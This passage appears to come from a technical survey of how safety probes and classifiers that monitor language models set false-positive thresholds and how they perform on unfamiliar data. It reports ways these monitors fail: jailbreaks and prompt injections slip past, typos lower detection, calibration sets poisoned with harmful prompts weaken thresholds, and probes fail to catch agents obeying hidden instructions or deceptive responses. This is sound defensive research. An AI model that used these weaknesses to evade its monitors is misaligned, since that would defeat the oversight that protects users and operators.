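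A cap on the false-positive rate seems better for comparing probes across papers, since research teams are unlikely to agree on how serious a false alarm is relative to a missed detection. A company setting up one service knows more about the consequences of each error there, so it has a better reason to weight the two errors instead.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, can be high while detection at a low FPR is poor. A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Assume that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores a normal distribution with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random harmful score S₁ and a random harmless score S₀ is then also normal, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. Therefore

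AUROC = P(S₁ − S₀ > 0) = Φ(d/√2), so d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An FPR of α requires a threshold of t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and the detection rate is the share of harmful scores above it:

D = P(S₁ ≥ t) = Φ(d − t)

For an FPR of 1%, the threshold t is 2.326. An AUROC of 0.95 gives d = √2 × 1.645 = 2.326, so the threshold falls on the mean of the harmful scores and the monitor misses half of the harmful texts. An AUROC of 0.99 gives d = √2 × 2.326 = 3.290 and a detection rate of Φ(3.290 − 2.326) = Φ(0.964), or 83%. The table shows other values.

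| AUROC | Detection at 5% FPR | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a small increase in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the share of harmful texts missed from 42% to 10%.

These figures depend on both groups of scores being equally spread out. If the standard deviation of the harmful scores is σ, the formulas become AUROC = Φ(d/√(1 + σ²)) and D = Φ((d − t)/σ). With an AUROC of 0.95, the detection rate at a 1% FPR is 75% if σ = 2 but 16% if σ = 0.5. An operator therefore can't work out from the AUROC alone how many harmful texts a monitor will catch.

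Real monitors show a similar gap. Gao tested a monitor that combines a probe with a text-only classifier on the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of high-stakes cases at a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 5%. This is partly because the threshold was cautious, and only 0.7% of the harmless conversations set off the alarm. At that rate, the equal-spread model predicts a detection rate of 48%.

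A more extreme case comes from AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey instructions that attackers hid in the data the agents read. Gao's probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would obey in a single attempt at a task. Yet at the threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the budget, so the threshold had to exceed the highest score in nearly every group of safe attempts. With 38 cases, the detection rate is uncertain, but it was clearly far lower than one would expect from the AUROC.

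A change to a probe can make it more useful while lowering its AUROC. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, optimizing only for FPRs up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% FPR limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach isn't reliable, since it failed with a 5% limit, where detection fell from 72% to 57%.

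Privacy researchers had a similar debate a few years earlier. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They also found that an existing attack with 60% accuracy identified no one at an FPR of 0.1%. They recommended reporting the detection rate at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale.

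The forum post *PSA* also asks alignment researchers to use a fixed false-positive rate (FPR), and suggests 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It responded to Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, whose AUROCs were so close to 1 that readers couldn't use them to tell whether a new probe was a real improvement.

AUROC has one practical advantage in that it uses every example in the test set. The detection rate at a 1% FPR depends on where the top 1% of harmless scores begins, and in a small test set that point may depend on only one or two texts. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to compare early designs on little data, but a poor basis for deciding whether to switch on an alarm.

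### What an alarm sets off

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends mostly on what happens after one. If the service blocks the exchange, a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) is hard on users. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would be blocked at least once on about 40% of days, assuming false alarms are independent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language-model classifiers they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. Even the best of those classifiers caught only 55% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR.

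False alarms also affect some users more than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses will set off a harmfulness monitor more often than someone who asks about recipes, and an average over all users won't show this. *NormDetect* (2026) addresses a similar problem in detecting machine-written posts on websites. It sets the FPR at 0.1% because wrongly flagging a human writer is the worse error. It then checks each section of the site separately and requires statistical confidence that no section's FPR exceeds 1%.

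If an alarm only triggers a second, more compute-intensive classifier, a false alarm uses some extra computation and perhaps causes a short delay, so the operator can set a much lower threshold. In the equal-spread model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of harmful texts at a 1% FPR but 93% at a 20% FPR. As a filter in the example service, it would pass on 93 harmful exchanges and about 200,000 harmless ones, reducing the second classifier's work by four-fifths. McKenzie and colleagues likewise suggest that their probes could be good first filters at FPRs of 20% to 40%.

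If the second classifier has a 0.1% FPR, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day on all traffic. If it ran only on text the probe flagged, it would raise about 200, assuming the two made unrelated mistakes. In practice, harmless text that triggers the probe probably often triggers the classifier too, so the number would be between 200 and 1,000.

The second classifier never sees harmful exchanges that the filter fails to flag, so it can make more sense to cap the filter's misses and minimize its false alarms. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, from August 2026, describes this version of the problem in medicine, where doctors want to rule out low-risk patients and spare them unnecessary procedures. A strict cap on misses leads to many false alarms. To catch 99% of harmful exchanges, the probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would have to send half of all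 harmless traffic to the second classifier.

A cascade can also have two thresholds, as in the version used by Kramár and colleagues. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the text to a language model when the score is in between. The upper threshold must be set for a low FPR because nothing checks the alarms above it, while the lower one must be set mainly to avoid misses.

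When alarms go to human reviewers, the number they can read limits the FPR. If a team can review 200 false alarms a day and the service handles a million exchanges a day, the FPR can't exceed 0.02%. A system that checks less data can have a much higher FPR for the same workload. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who search a company's directory of users and computers. Its threshold allows an average of fewer than one false alarm per customer per day. In one validation set, that meant a detection rate of 57% and an FPR of 8%, which would be far too high for a chatbot with a million exchanges a day.

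People also stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. There were no such experiments on computer security at the time, so the 50% figure is only a rough guide. Axelsson also mentions advice to burglars to break in during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react. If reviewers of chatbot alarms behave similarly, they could ignore a real attack flagged by a monitor whose alarms are right only 1% of the time.

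The operator also has to decide what counts as one item. An AI agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and the monitor may score each of them. Gao points out that one false alarm is enough to interrupt the task. With an FPR of p per step and n independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per step, this is 9.6% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. The steps of one task usually resemble each other, so the real figure may be lower, but it can't be lower than p.

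The 1% false-positive rate is a convention that lets researchers compare monitors, probably chosen in part because test sets are small. The largest test set of McKenzie and colleagues contains about 1,500 low-stakes conversations, so a 1% rate corresponds to about 15 false alarms and a 0.1% rate to one or two. Their smallest contains 43, too few to measure even a 1% rate. That rate may be ten or a hundred times too high for a service that blocks users, but needlessly strict for a probe that only selects text for a second classifier.

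A 1% false-positive rate can also mean different things depending on which harmless texts a team uses to measure it. At the same threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If one harmless prompt in a hundred were a security question and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the overall rate would be 0.76%. A team that tested only on security questions and required a 1% rate would have to raise the threshold, and would miss more attacks to prevent false alarms that few of its users would see.

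## How the threshold is computed from harmless examples

The threshold calculation is short but easy to get wrong. An operator who wants a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) runs the finished probe on harmless texts and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach.

### The percentile rule

1. Collect harmless texts that played no part in training the probe. They form the calibration set.
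2. Compute the probe score of each text in exactly the way the monitor will compute it in use.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Put the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that 1% of the texts are at or above it, and freeze it.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) gives the usual cutoff for m harmless texts and a false positive rate of α. With the scores ranked from lowest to highest, it is the score in position ⌈m(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 texts and a 1% rate, this is the 990th score. The threshold goes just above it, so the ten texts with higher scores set off the alarm.

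The rule fails when many texts share a score, which can happen if the monitor rounds its scores. If the 40 highest of the 1,000 texts have the same score, a threshold at that score flags 4% of the texts, and any higher threshold flags none. Gao flags only texts that score strictly above the chosen calibration score. Ties can then make the monitor flag too few texts, but they can't raise the FPR.

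The calibration texts must be new to the probe. A probe tends to score the harmless texts it was trained on lower than new harmless texts, so a threshold based on its training texts would be too low. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) split the harmless examples in half, using one half for training and the other for the threshold. Their method can also make several random splits, train a classifier for each and combine their decisions by vote.

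Checking the false positive rate requires a separate set of harmless texts, because the threshold was chosen to give a rate of 1% on the calibration set. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate on one part of their harmless prompts and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 different splits, so their results don't depend on any single one. Their main concern is that a frozen threshold can stop giving the intended rate when the model changes.

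### How far off the threshold can be

If ten of 1,000 harmless calibration texts score above the threshold, the monitor may flag somewhat more or less than 1% of all harmless texts, because a different 1,000 texts would have given a different threshold. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that is roughly 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms daily.

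The precision of the estimated false positive rate (FPR) depends mainly on the number of alarms in the calibration set. With k alarms, the relative error is typically about 1/√k, or 32% for ten alarms and 10% for a hundred. For the same relative precision, an operator who wants an FPR of 0.1% therefore needs ten times as many harmless texts as one who wants 1%.

The true FPR is also about as likely to be above the target as below it. Tong, Feng and Li generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 points each, with both classes equally common. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with an FPR of at most 5% on that data. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

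### How many harmless texts a guarantee takes

An operator who has to keep the false positive rate (FPR) under a cap needs a safety margin. Let α be the cap and δ the chance of exceeding it that the operator will accept, for example 5%. Let t* be the score that a share α of all harmless texts exceed. The operator doesn't know t*, but any threshold at or above it keeps the FPR within the cap.

The strictest threshold that n calibration texts can supply is their highest score, with an alarm only for texts that score above it. This threshold is too low only if all n scores are below t*. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of being below t*, so if the texts are independent,

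P(true FPR > α) = (1 − α)ⁿ

This has to be at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% cap with 95% confidence, the minimum is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 harmless texts. A 1% cap requires 299, and a 0.1% cap requires 2,995. At this confidence level, the minimum is roughly 3 divided by the cap.

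With only the minimum, the threshold is usually much stricter than the cap requires. On average, about 0.3% of new harmless texts score above the highest of 299, so the monitor misses harmful texts that it would have caught at a 1% FPR. A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. If the operator uses the r-th highest score, the threshold is too low only if fewer than r calibration texts score above t*. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so

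P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of n. Tong, Feng and Li use the lowest threshold for which this probability is at most δ. The table shows what their method does to a 1% target.

| Harmless calibration texts | Alarms among them under the percentile rule | 95% range for the true FPR under that rule | Alarms among them if the 1% cap must hold with 95% confidence |
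|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | no threshold qualifies |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 83 |

The guarantee has little effect on the threshold when the operator has 10,000 harmless texts. With only 1,000, the operator has to set a threshold so strict that it produces fewer than half the false alarms the cap allows, and the probe misses some texts it would otherwise have caught.

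Gao's probe for predicting refusals shows the size of this trade-off on real data. Gao calibrated it on 372 requests that the model had answered. In the test, the plain threshold for a 10% FPR flagged 11.4% of answered requests and caught 81.3% of refused ones. The threshold with a 95% guarantee flagged 8.7% and caught 77.8%. Catching 3.5 percentage points fewer refused requests seems acceptable for staying under the cap, although an operator who only wants to compare two probes has no reason to use the stricter threshold.

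Smaller calibration sets require higher thresholds. For the high-stakes conversations, Gao had 69 harmless calibration texts, just above the minimum for a 5% cap on false alarms, so the threshold had to be the highest of the 69 scores. On average, 1.4% of new harmless texts score above the highest of 69. This explains why Gao's combined monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless conversations under the 5% cap.

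Gao had even less data for ST-WebAgentBench, which tests AI agents that operate business software in a browser. Guaranteeing a 10% cap on the FPR takes 29 independent harmless items, but Gao had only 23, which can guarantee a cap of about 12% at best. Gao's monitor therefore never raises an alarm on this test, and Gao doesn't count the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

Another option is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores, which removes the minimum number of held-back examples. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset with 181 patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. A 5% cap on the share of mesothelioma cases that a classifier gets wrong would require holding back 59 such cases from training, almost twice as many as the dataset contains. They instead assume that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution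 and calculate the threshold from that.

Assuming that harmless scores follow a normal distribution is risky for a probe, because the threshold lies far out in the tail, where there are few examples to test the assumption. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured harmfulness along a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Lowering the false positive rate (FPR) from 1% to 0.1% required raising the threshold by 1.3 standard deviations of the harmless scores, whereas a normal distribution would have required only 0.76. An operator who measured the 1% threshold correctly and then used the normal curve to estimate the 0.1% threshold would set it too low and get an FPR above 0.1%.

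All these sample sizes assume that the texts are independent. A thousand messages from 20 users, or a thousand variations on 20 themes written by a language model, contain much less information about the tail than a thousand unrelated messages. Tong, Feng and Li list the independence assumption as a limitation of their method.

### Counting steps or tasks

A threshold controls the false alarm rate only for the kind of item in the calibration set. If the operator sets a 1% rate for single steps of an AI agent's work, a ten-step task has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm when the steps are independent. Gao shows that this chance can reach 10% when they aren't, which happens if no task has more than one false alarm.

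If each task has ten steps, the operator could limit false alarms to 1% of tasks by lowering the false alarm rate per step to about 0.1%. Setting that threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 2,981 independent harmless steps. Alternatively, the operator could score each task by its highest-scoring step and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. For the same confidence, this takes 299 harmless tasks, or 2,990 steps. The two methods need about the same amount of data, but only the second still works when the steps of a task resemble each other, as they usually do. The calibration tasks need to be about as long as the tasks in use, because a longer task has more chances to produce a high score.

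A chatbot monitor may score a response as the model writes it. If the operator wants to interrupt at most 1% of harmless responses, the calibration score for each response has to be the highest value that the monitor would have compared with the threshold during writing, because the score of the finished response may be lower.

### A percentile taken over tokens

An error of this kind affected a prominent result on deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their contrastive probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios, at a 1% false positive rate. The probe scores a response by averaging its token readings, so the right threshold is the 99th percentile of those averages over the harmless calibration responses.

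When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the reported performance only by copying what appeared to be a mistake in the released code. The code pooled the token readings from all the calibration responses and used their 99th percentile as the threshold for whole responses. Taking the percentile over responses instead lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-playing set from 96% to 73.2%.

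The correction lowered detection, so it must have raised the threshold. The pooled threshold was therefore too low, and the probe presumably flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. This is surprising because response scores are averages, which vary less than single token scores. The 99th percentile should be higher for tokens than for responses, which would have made the original threshold too high.

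Differences in length can reverse this. Suppose the calibration set has 98 responses of 200 tokens each, with token readings spread evenly between −4 and 0, so each response averages about −2. The set also has two responses of five tokens each, one with readings of 3 throughout and the other with readings of 4. These short responses contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled percentile, which is about −0.04. At that threshold, only the two short responses set off the alarm, so the FPR is 2%, twice the target.

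If the percentile is taken over responses, only one of the 100 may set off the alarm, so the threshold has to be above 3. The probe would then miss a deceptive response with an average of 2, which the pooled threshold would have caught. These numbers are invented to show how pooling can hide a response-level FPR of 2%. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the pooled threshold was too low in the real data.

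Without the two short responses, the same mistake would have had the opposite effect. The pooled threshold would still be close to 0, but every harmless response would average about −2, so the monitor would needlessly miss deceptive responses that average −1. A pooled percentile can therefore make a probe look better or worse than it is.

The operator can detect such an error, which AUROC doesn't show, by measuring the percentage of whole responses in a fresh harmless set that score above the threshold. If it is far from 1%, something is wrong. Shire and Kim still cite the uncorrected result as a 4% miss rate.

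### Which harmless texts to use

Everyday instructions are the easiest calibration data to get. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. Using the same collection for every model makes the results easier to compare. But deception probes are prone to false alarms on text that is rare in such a collection. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which these probes often flagged fiction and role-play. They also cite evidence that some related classifiers mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, rather than honesty from deception.

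Suppose a threshold flags 1% of harmless everyday answers but 15% of harmless stories. If a fifth of a service's harmless traffic is stories and the rest is everyday answers, its overall false positive rate is 3.8%. The operator wouldn't learn this from a calibration set without stories, however large it was.

Collections of real chats are closer to what a service handles. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors, including two activation probes, to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Karne's main result was that the monitors catch a smaller share of the harmful requests a model answers than of those it refuses. This result also held with thresholds set on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats.

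Real chats also contain some harmful ones, which tend to score high and so raise the threshold if nobody removes them. Shire and Kim tested an extreme case in which an attacker slips the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts into a calibration set of 1,000. Those ten prompts filled the whole top 1%, and the resulting threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Accidental contamination is likely to have a milder effect in the same direction. The operator should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration texts before trusting the threshold, which means reading only about ten texts when the set has 1,000 and the target is 1%.

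Harmless text on the same sensitive subject is the most likely of the three kinds to cause false alarms. A threshold set only on harmless questions about poisons might suit a service for toxicologists, but it would be too high for a general chatbot, as would one set only on harmless security questions. For most services, such text is more useful as a second check, with its own limit on false alarms.

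*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first-generation system of text classifiers, uses several limits in this way. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the classifiers that read inputs and outputs. It kept the combination that caught the most attacks while satisfying three caps on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than without the classifiers on WildChat conversations with several turns
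- at most 5% on single WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points more than without the classifiers on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's own service, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. With a single probe, the operator can calculate a threshold for each set of harmless examples and use the highest, which keeps every set within its cap.

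Some thresholds are set using harmful examples instead of harmless ones. In one of the later two-stage systems described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, they set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. About 10% of traffic then goes to the second classifier, whose threshold would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. The first threshold determines how much traffic reaches the second classifier, so the operator has to check that the second classifier can handle it.

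A statistical guarantee on the FPR can fail when the calibration data differ from the data the probe is later used on. Gao calibrated a probe on 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, a test of agents that read data containing hidden instructions, and chose a threshold that should have kept the FPR below 10% with 95% confidence. The probe then flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%) from different user tasks. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%.

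At the 5% false-alarm budget, Gao's text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. Both percentages are very uncertain because they come from two false alarms, both in Slack tasks. To cap the false-alarm rate for Slack separately at 5% with 95% confidence, Gao would have needed at least 59 harmless Slack cases for calibration alone.

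## Harmfulness probes tested on requests unlike their training data

A correctly computed threshold limits false alarms, but it can't make a probe detect forms of harm that were absent from its training texts. To measure how often a probe detects such harm, researchers train it on some sources of text and test it on others.

### High-stakes conversations from six other sources

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic messages averaging 99 tokens and tested them on six datasets that other people made. GPT-4o rated the stakes of these texts too. The team discarded texts with middling or uncertain ratings and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones.

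| Dataset | Content | Test texts | Average tokens | Human agreement with GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 | 75% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 | 87% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% |
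| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 92% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% |

The last column comes from a check in which team members rated about 20 texts per dataset. Overall, they agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of texts and with each other on 78%, so GPT-4o's labels seem about as good as a person's. But GPT-4o also wrote and filtered the training messages, so a probe may do well partly by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high-stakes text.

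The probes ranked texts from outside their training data well, with an AUROC of 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. Detection at this false positive rate was low on every dataset except the medical reports.

The probes compared very differently with language-model classifiers on the two datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had not used at all during development. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every classifier except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations they read. The stakes are especially debatable in this dataset, and the team suspects that Llama-3.3-70B's ratings of them are closer to GPT-4o's. On Mental Health, the probes did worse than nearly every classifier. They raised false alarms on very short posts such as "What's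 the schedule?" and on long posts about depression in which the writer mostly described ways of coping.

On ToolACE, the probes made the opposite error and missed many high-stakes requests that looked routine without their context. For example, a request for a stock price is high-stakes if the assistant supplies live data to traders.

Training on a few labeled examples from the target data helps. Four of the six datasets had separate development texts, so the team took a probe trained on synthetic messages and trained it further on a small sample of the development texts, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 texts raised the mean AUROC, and with more, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic messages remained useful even when 256 real texts were available. McKenzie and colleagues report this gain only in AUROC, so it isn't clear how far it would raise the 43%. Even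 a sample of 32 includes 16 high-stakes texts, and a new service may struggle to find that many real examples of the harm it wants to catch.

### Harm or the form of the request

High-stakes text is a broad category that includes many innocent medical questions. Most other studies instead train probes to recognize malicious requests, and their results on new data are often much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven open models. The harmless training texts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new texts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

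Wang and colleagues used each classifier's default cutoff instead of setting a threshold for a fixed false positive rate. At that cutoff, every classifier flagged at least 4.8% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, another outside dataset. Reducing that to 1% would require a higher threshold, which would catch even fewer harmful requests. One classifier on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 14.4% of Dolly and 13.0% of HarmBench, no better than flagging texts at random.

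To find out what the classifiers had learned, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o then rephrased the sentences from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process.

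So the form of a request was often enough to set off the alarm. This doesn't prove that the classifiers ignored harm altogether, because their training data included few harmless texts of this form from which they could have learned to disregard it. Tests on familiar data can't show whether a classifier detects harm, since one that only counts words and short phrases was also over 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tried. The information was therefore available to the models, but the probes had learned to rely on something easier to detect.

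*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a much better result from a similarly narrow training set of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. On 12 small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the probes separated harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from harmless ones in Alpaca with a mean AUROC of 0.96. At a 1% FPR, they detected an average of 79.7% of harmful requests. However, 370 of the 670 harmful requests used to measure that rate came from AdvBench, which was also the training source, so the rate on unfamiliar requests alone is probably lower.

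Before training, Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation at the end of every request. AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions almost never do, so the full stop alone separates them with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that reads only the last token is especially likely to pick up a cue like this.

The grammar of the requests may explain much of the disagreement. AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands, while the harmful collections that Wang and colleagues trained on consist mostly of questions. Their classifiers could therefore learn to label questions harmful and commands harmless, and so miss the harmful commands in AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer used commands as both harmful and harmless examples, so his probes had to rely on some other difference. Grammar may still have helped them somewhat, because they separated HarmBench from XSTest, which is mostly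 questions, even better than from Alpaca, although XSTest is supposed to be the harder test.

### Leaving whole datasets out of training

A probe trained on many sources is less likely to rely on the quirks of any one. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets with 105,000 texts and tested classifiers on each dataset after training them on the others. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work showed the usual random split overstates AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

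David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used the same method and also measured detection at a 1% FPR. Their data include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (text meant to override the instructions a model has already received). They compared the malicious texts in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless texts. The table gives the results for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B when the dataset being tested was left out of its training. The last column is for the same kind of probe with an extra instruction added after the user's message.

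| Dataset left out of training | Malicious content | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.983 | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.809 | 24.2% | 44.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 0.917 | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks | 0.892 | 15.9% | 52.5% |
| Jayavibhav | Prompt injections | 0.954 | 33.9% | 30.5% |
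| Deepset | Prompt injections | 0.800 | 5.9% | 30.5% |
| Mosscap | Prompt injections, many aimed at a password | 0.828 | 4.9% | 31.6% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 0.971 | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 0.923 | 36.4% | 61.2% |

The system adds an instruction for the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the last token of this instruction, and the system then discards the added text, so the answer the user sees doesn't change. Adding the instruction raised average detection by 19.6 points from 31% on Llama and by 24.2 points from 18% on a Gemma model, but by only 4.5 points from 30% on a Qwen model.

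David and Fomin also tried an instruction that named the two classes "A" and "B" instead of giving them meaningful labels. On Llama, it improved the average AUROC about as much as the meaningful labels did (3.6 points against 3.8), but it lowered detection at a 1% FPR by 8.4 points.

These tests don't quite measure whether a probe trained on some kinds of harm catches others. When AdvBench is left out, the probe still trains on HarmBench, which contains many similar requests. A stricter test would remove every text about, say, weapons from all the training datasets and then measure detection on weapons. The high figure for AdvBench and the low ones for Deepset and Mosscap suggest that a probe does best when something similar remains in training, though HarmBench is an exception.

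### Moving a threshold to new kinds of text

For the 1% FPR results in the table, the threshold was set on the shared harmless pool. An operator usually has to set a threshold on familiar text and keep it when the requests change, a situation Luo and colleagues studied. Their method feeds measurements of the model's attention into a set of decision trees, rather than using a linear probe on the residual stream, but it serves the same purpose. Linear classifiers on the same measurements performed worse on new text, with a mean AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees.

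The team measured performance partly by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right. On new prompts from the training source, the score had an AUROC of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.925. On WildJailbreak, the AUROC fell to 0.850 and the F1 at the old threshold fell to 0.559. Much of the fall in F1 came from a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts rather than a badly placed threshold. After the team adjusted for the mix, a threshold chosen on the original data had an F1 of 0.790, almost the same as the 0.796 for the best possible threshold.

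Detection suffered more when the false-positive rate had to stay low. When Luo and colleagues set the threshold from the highest-scoring harmless prompts in the original data, the probe caught only 3% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts. With a threshold suited to WildJailbreak, it would have caught 25%. The original threshold was too high because it depended on the few highest scores among harmless prompts, which differed between datasets.

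They also tested which harmful prompts the score caught by wrapping 100 harmful requests in jailbreak text and sending them to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a harmful answer to 27. With a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the score caught 42.5% of the attacks that failed but only 4 of the 27 that worked. The exact gap is uncertain because so few attacks worked. On Mistral, which complied with most of the requests anyway, the score was about as likely to rank successful attacks above failed ones as below. Still, a detection rate that counts every harmful request equally can make a monitor look more useful than it is, as Karne also found with requests that the model refuses on its own.

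### Ordinary typos

Small misspellings can keep a probe from detecting a malicious request, even one from a familiar source. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message, using 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. The probe caught 97.4% of malicious texts at a 1% false positive rate.

They then added mistakes people make when typing in a hurry, such as hitting a neighboring key, capitalizing the wrong letter or ending a question with a full stop. With an average of 3.3 changed characters per text, detection fell to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The detection rate was measured after resetting the threshold on misspelled harmless texts, so recalibration can't fix the problem. The model could still mostly interpret the misspelled texts. When asked for the capital of "Crance", it interpreted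 the word as France and answered Paris.

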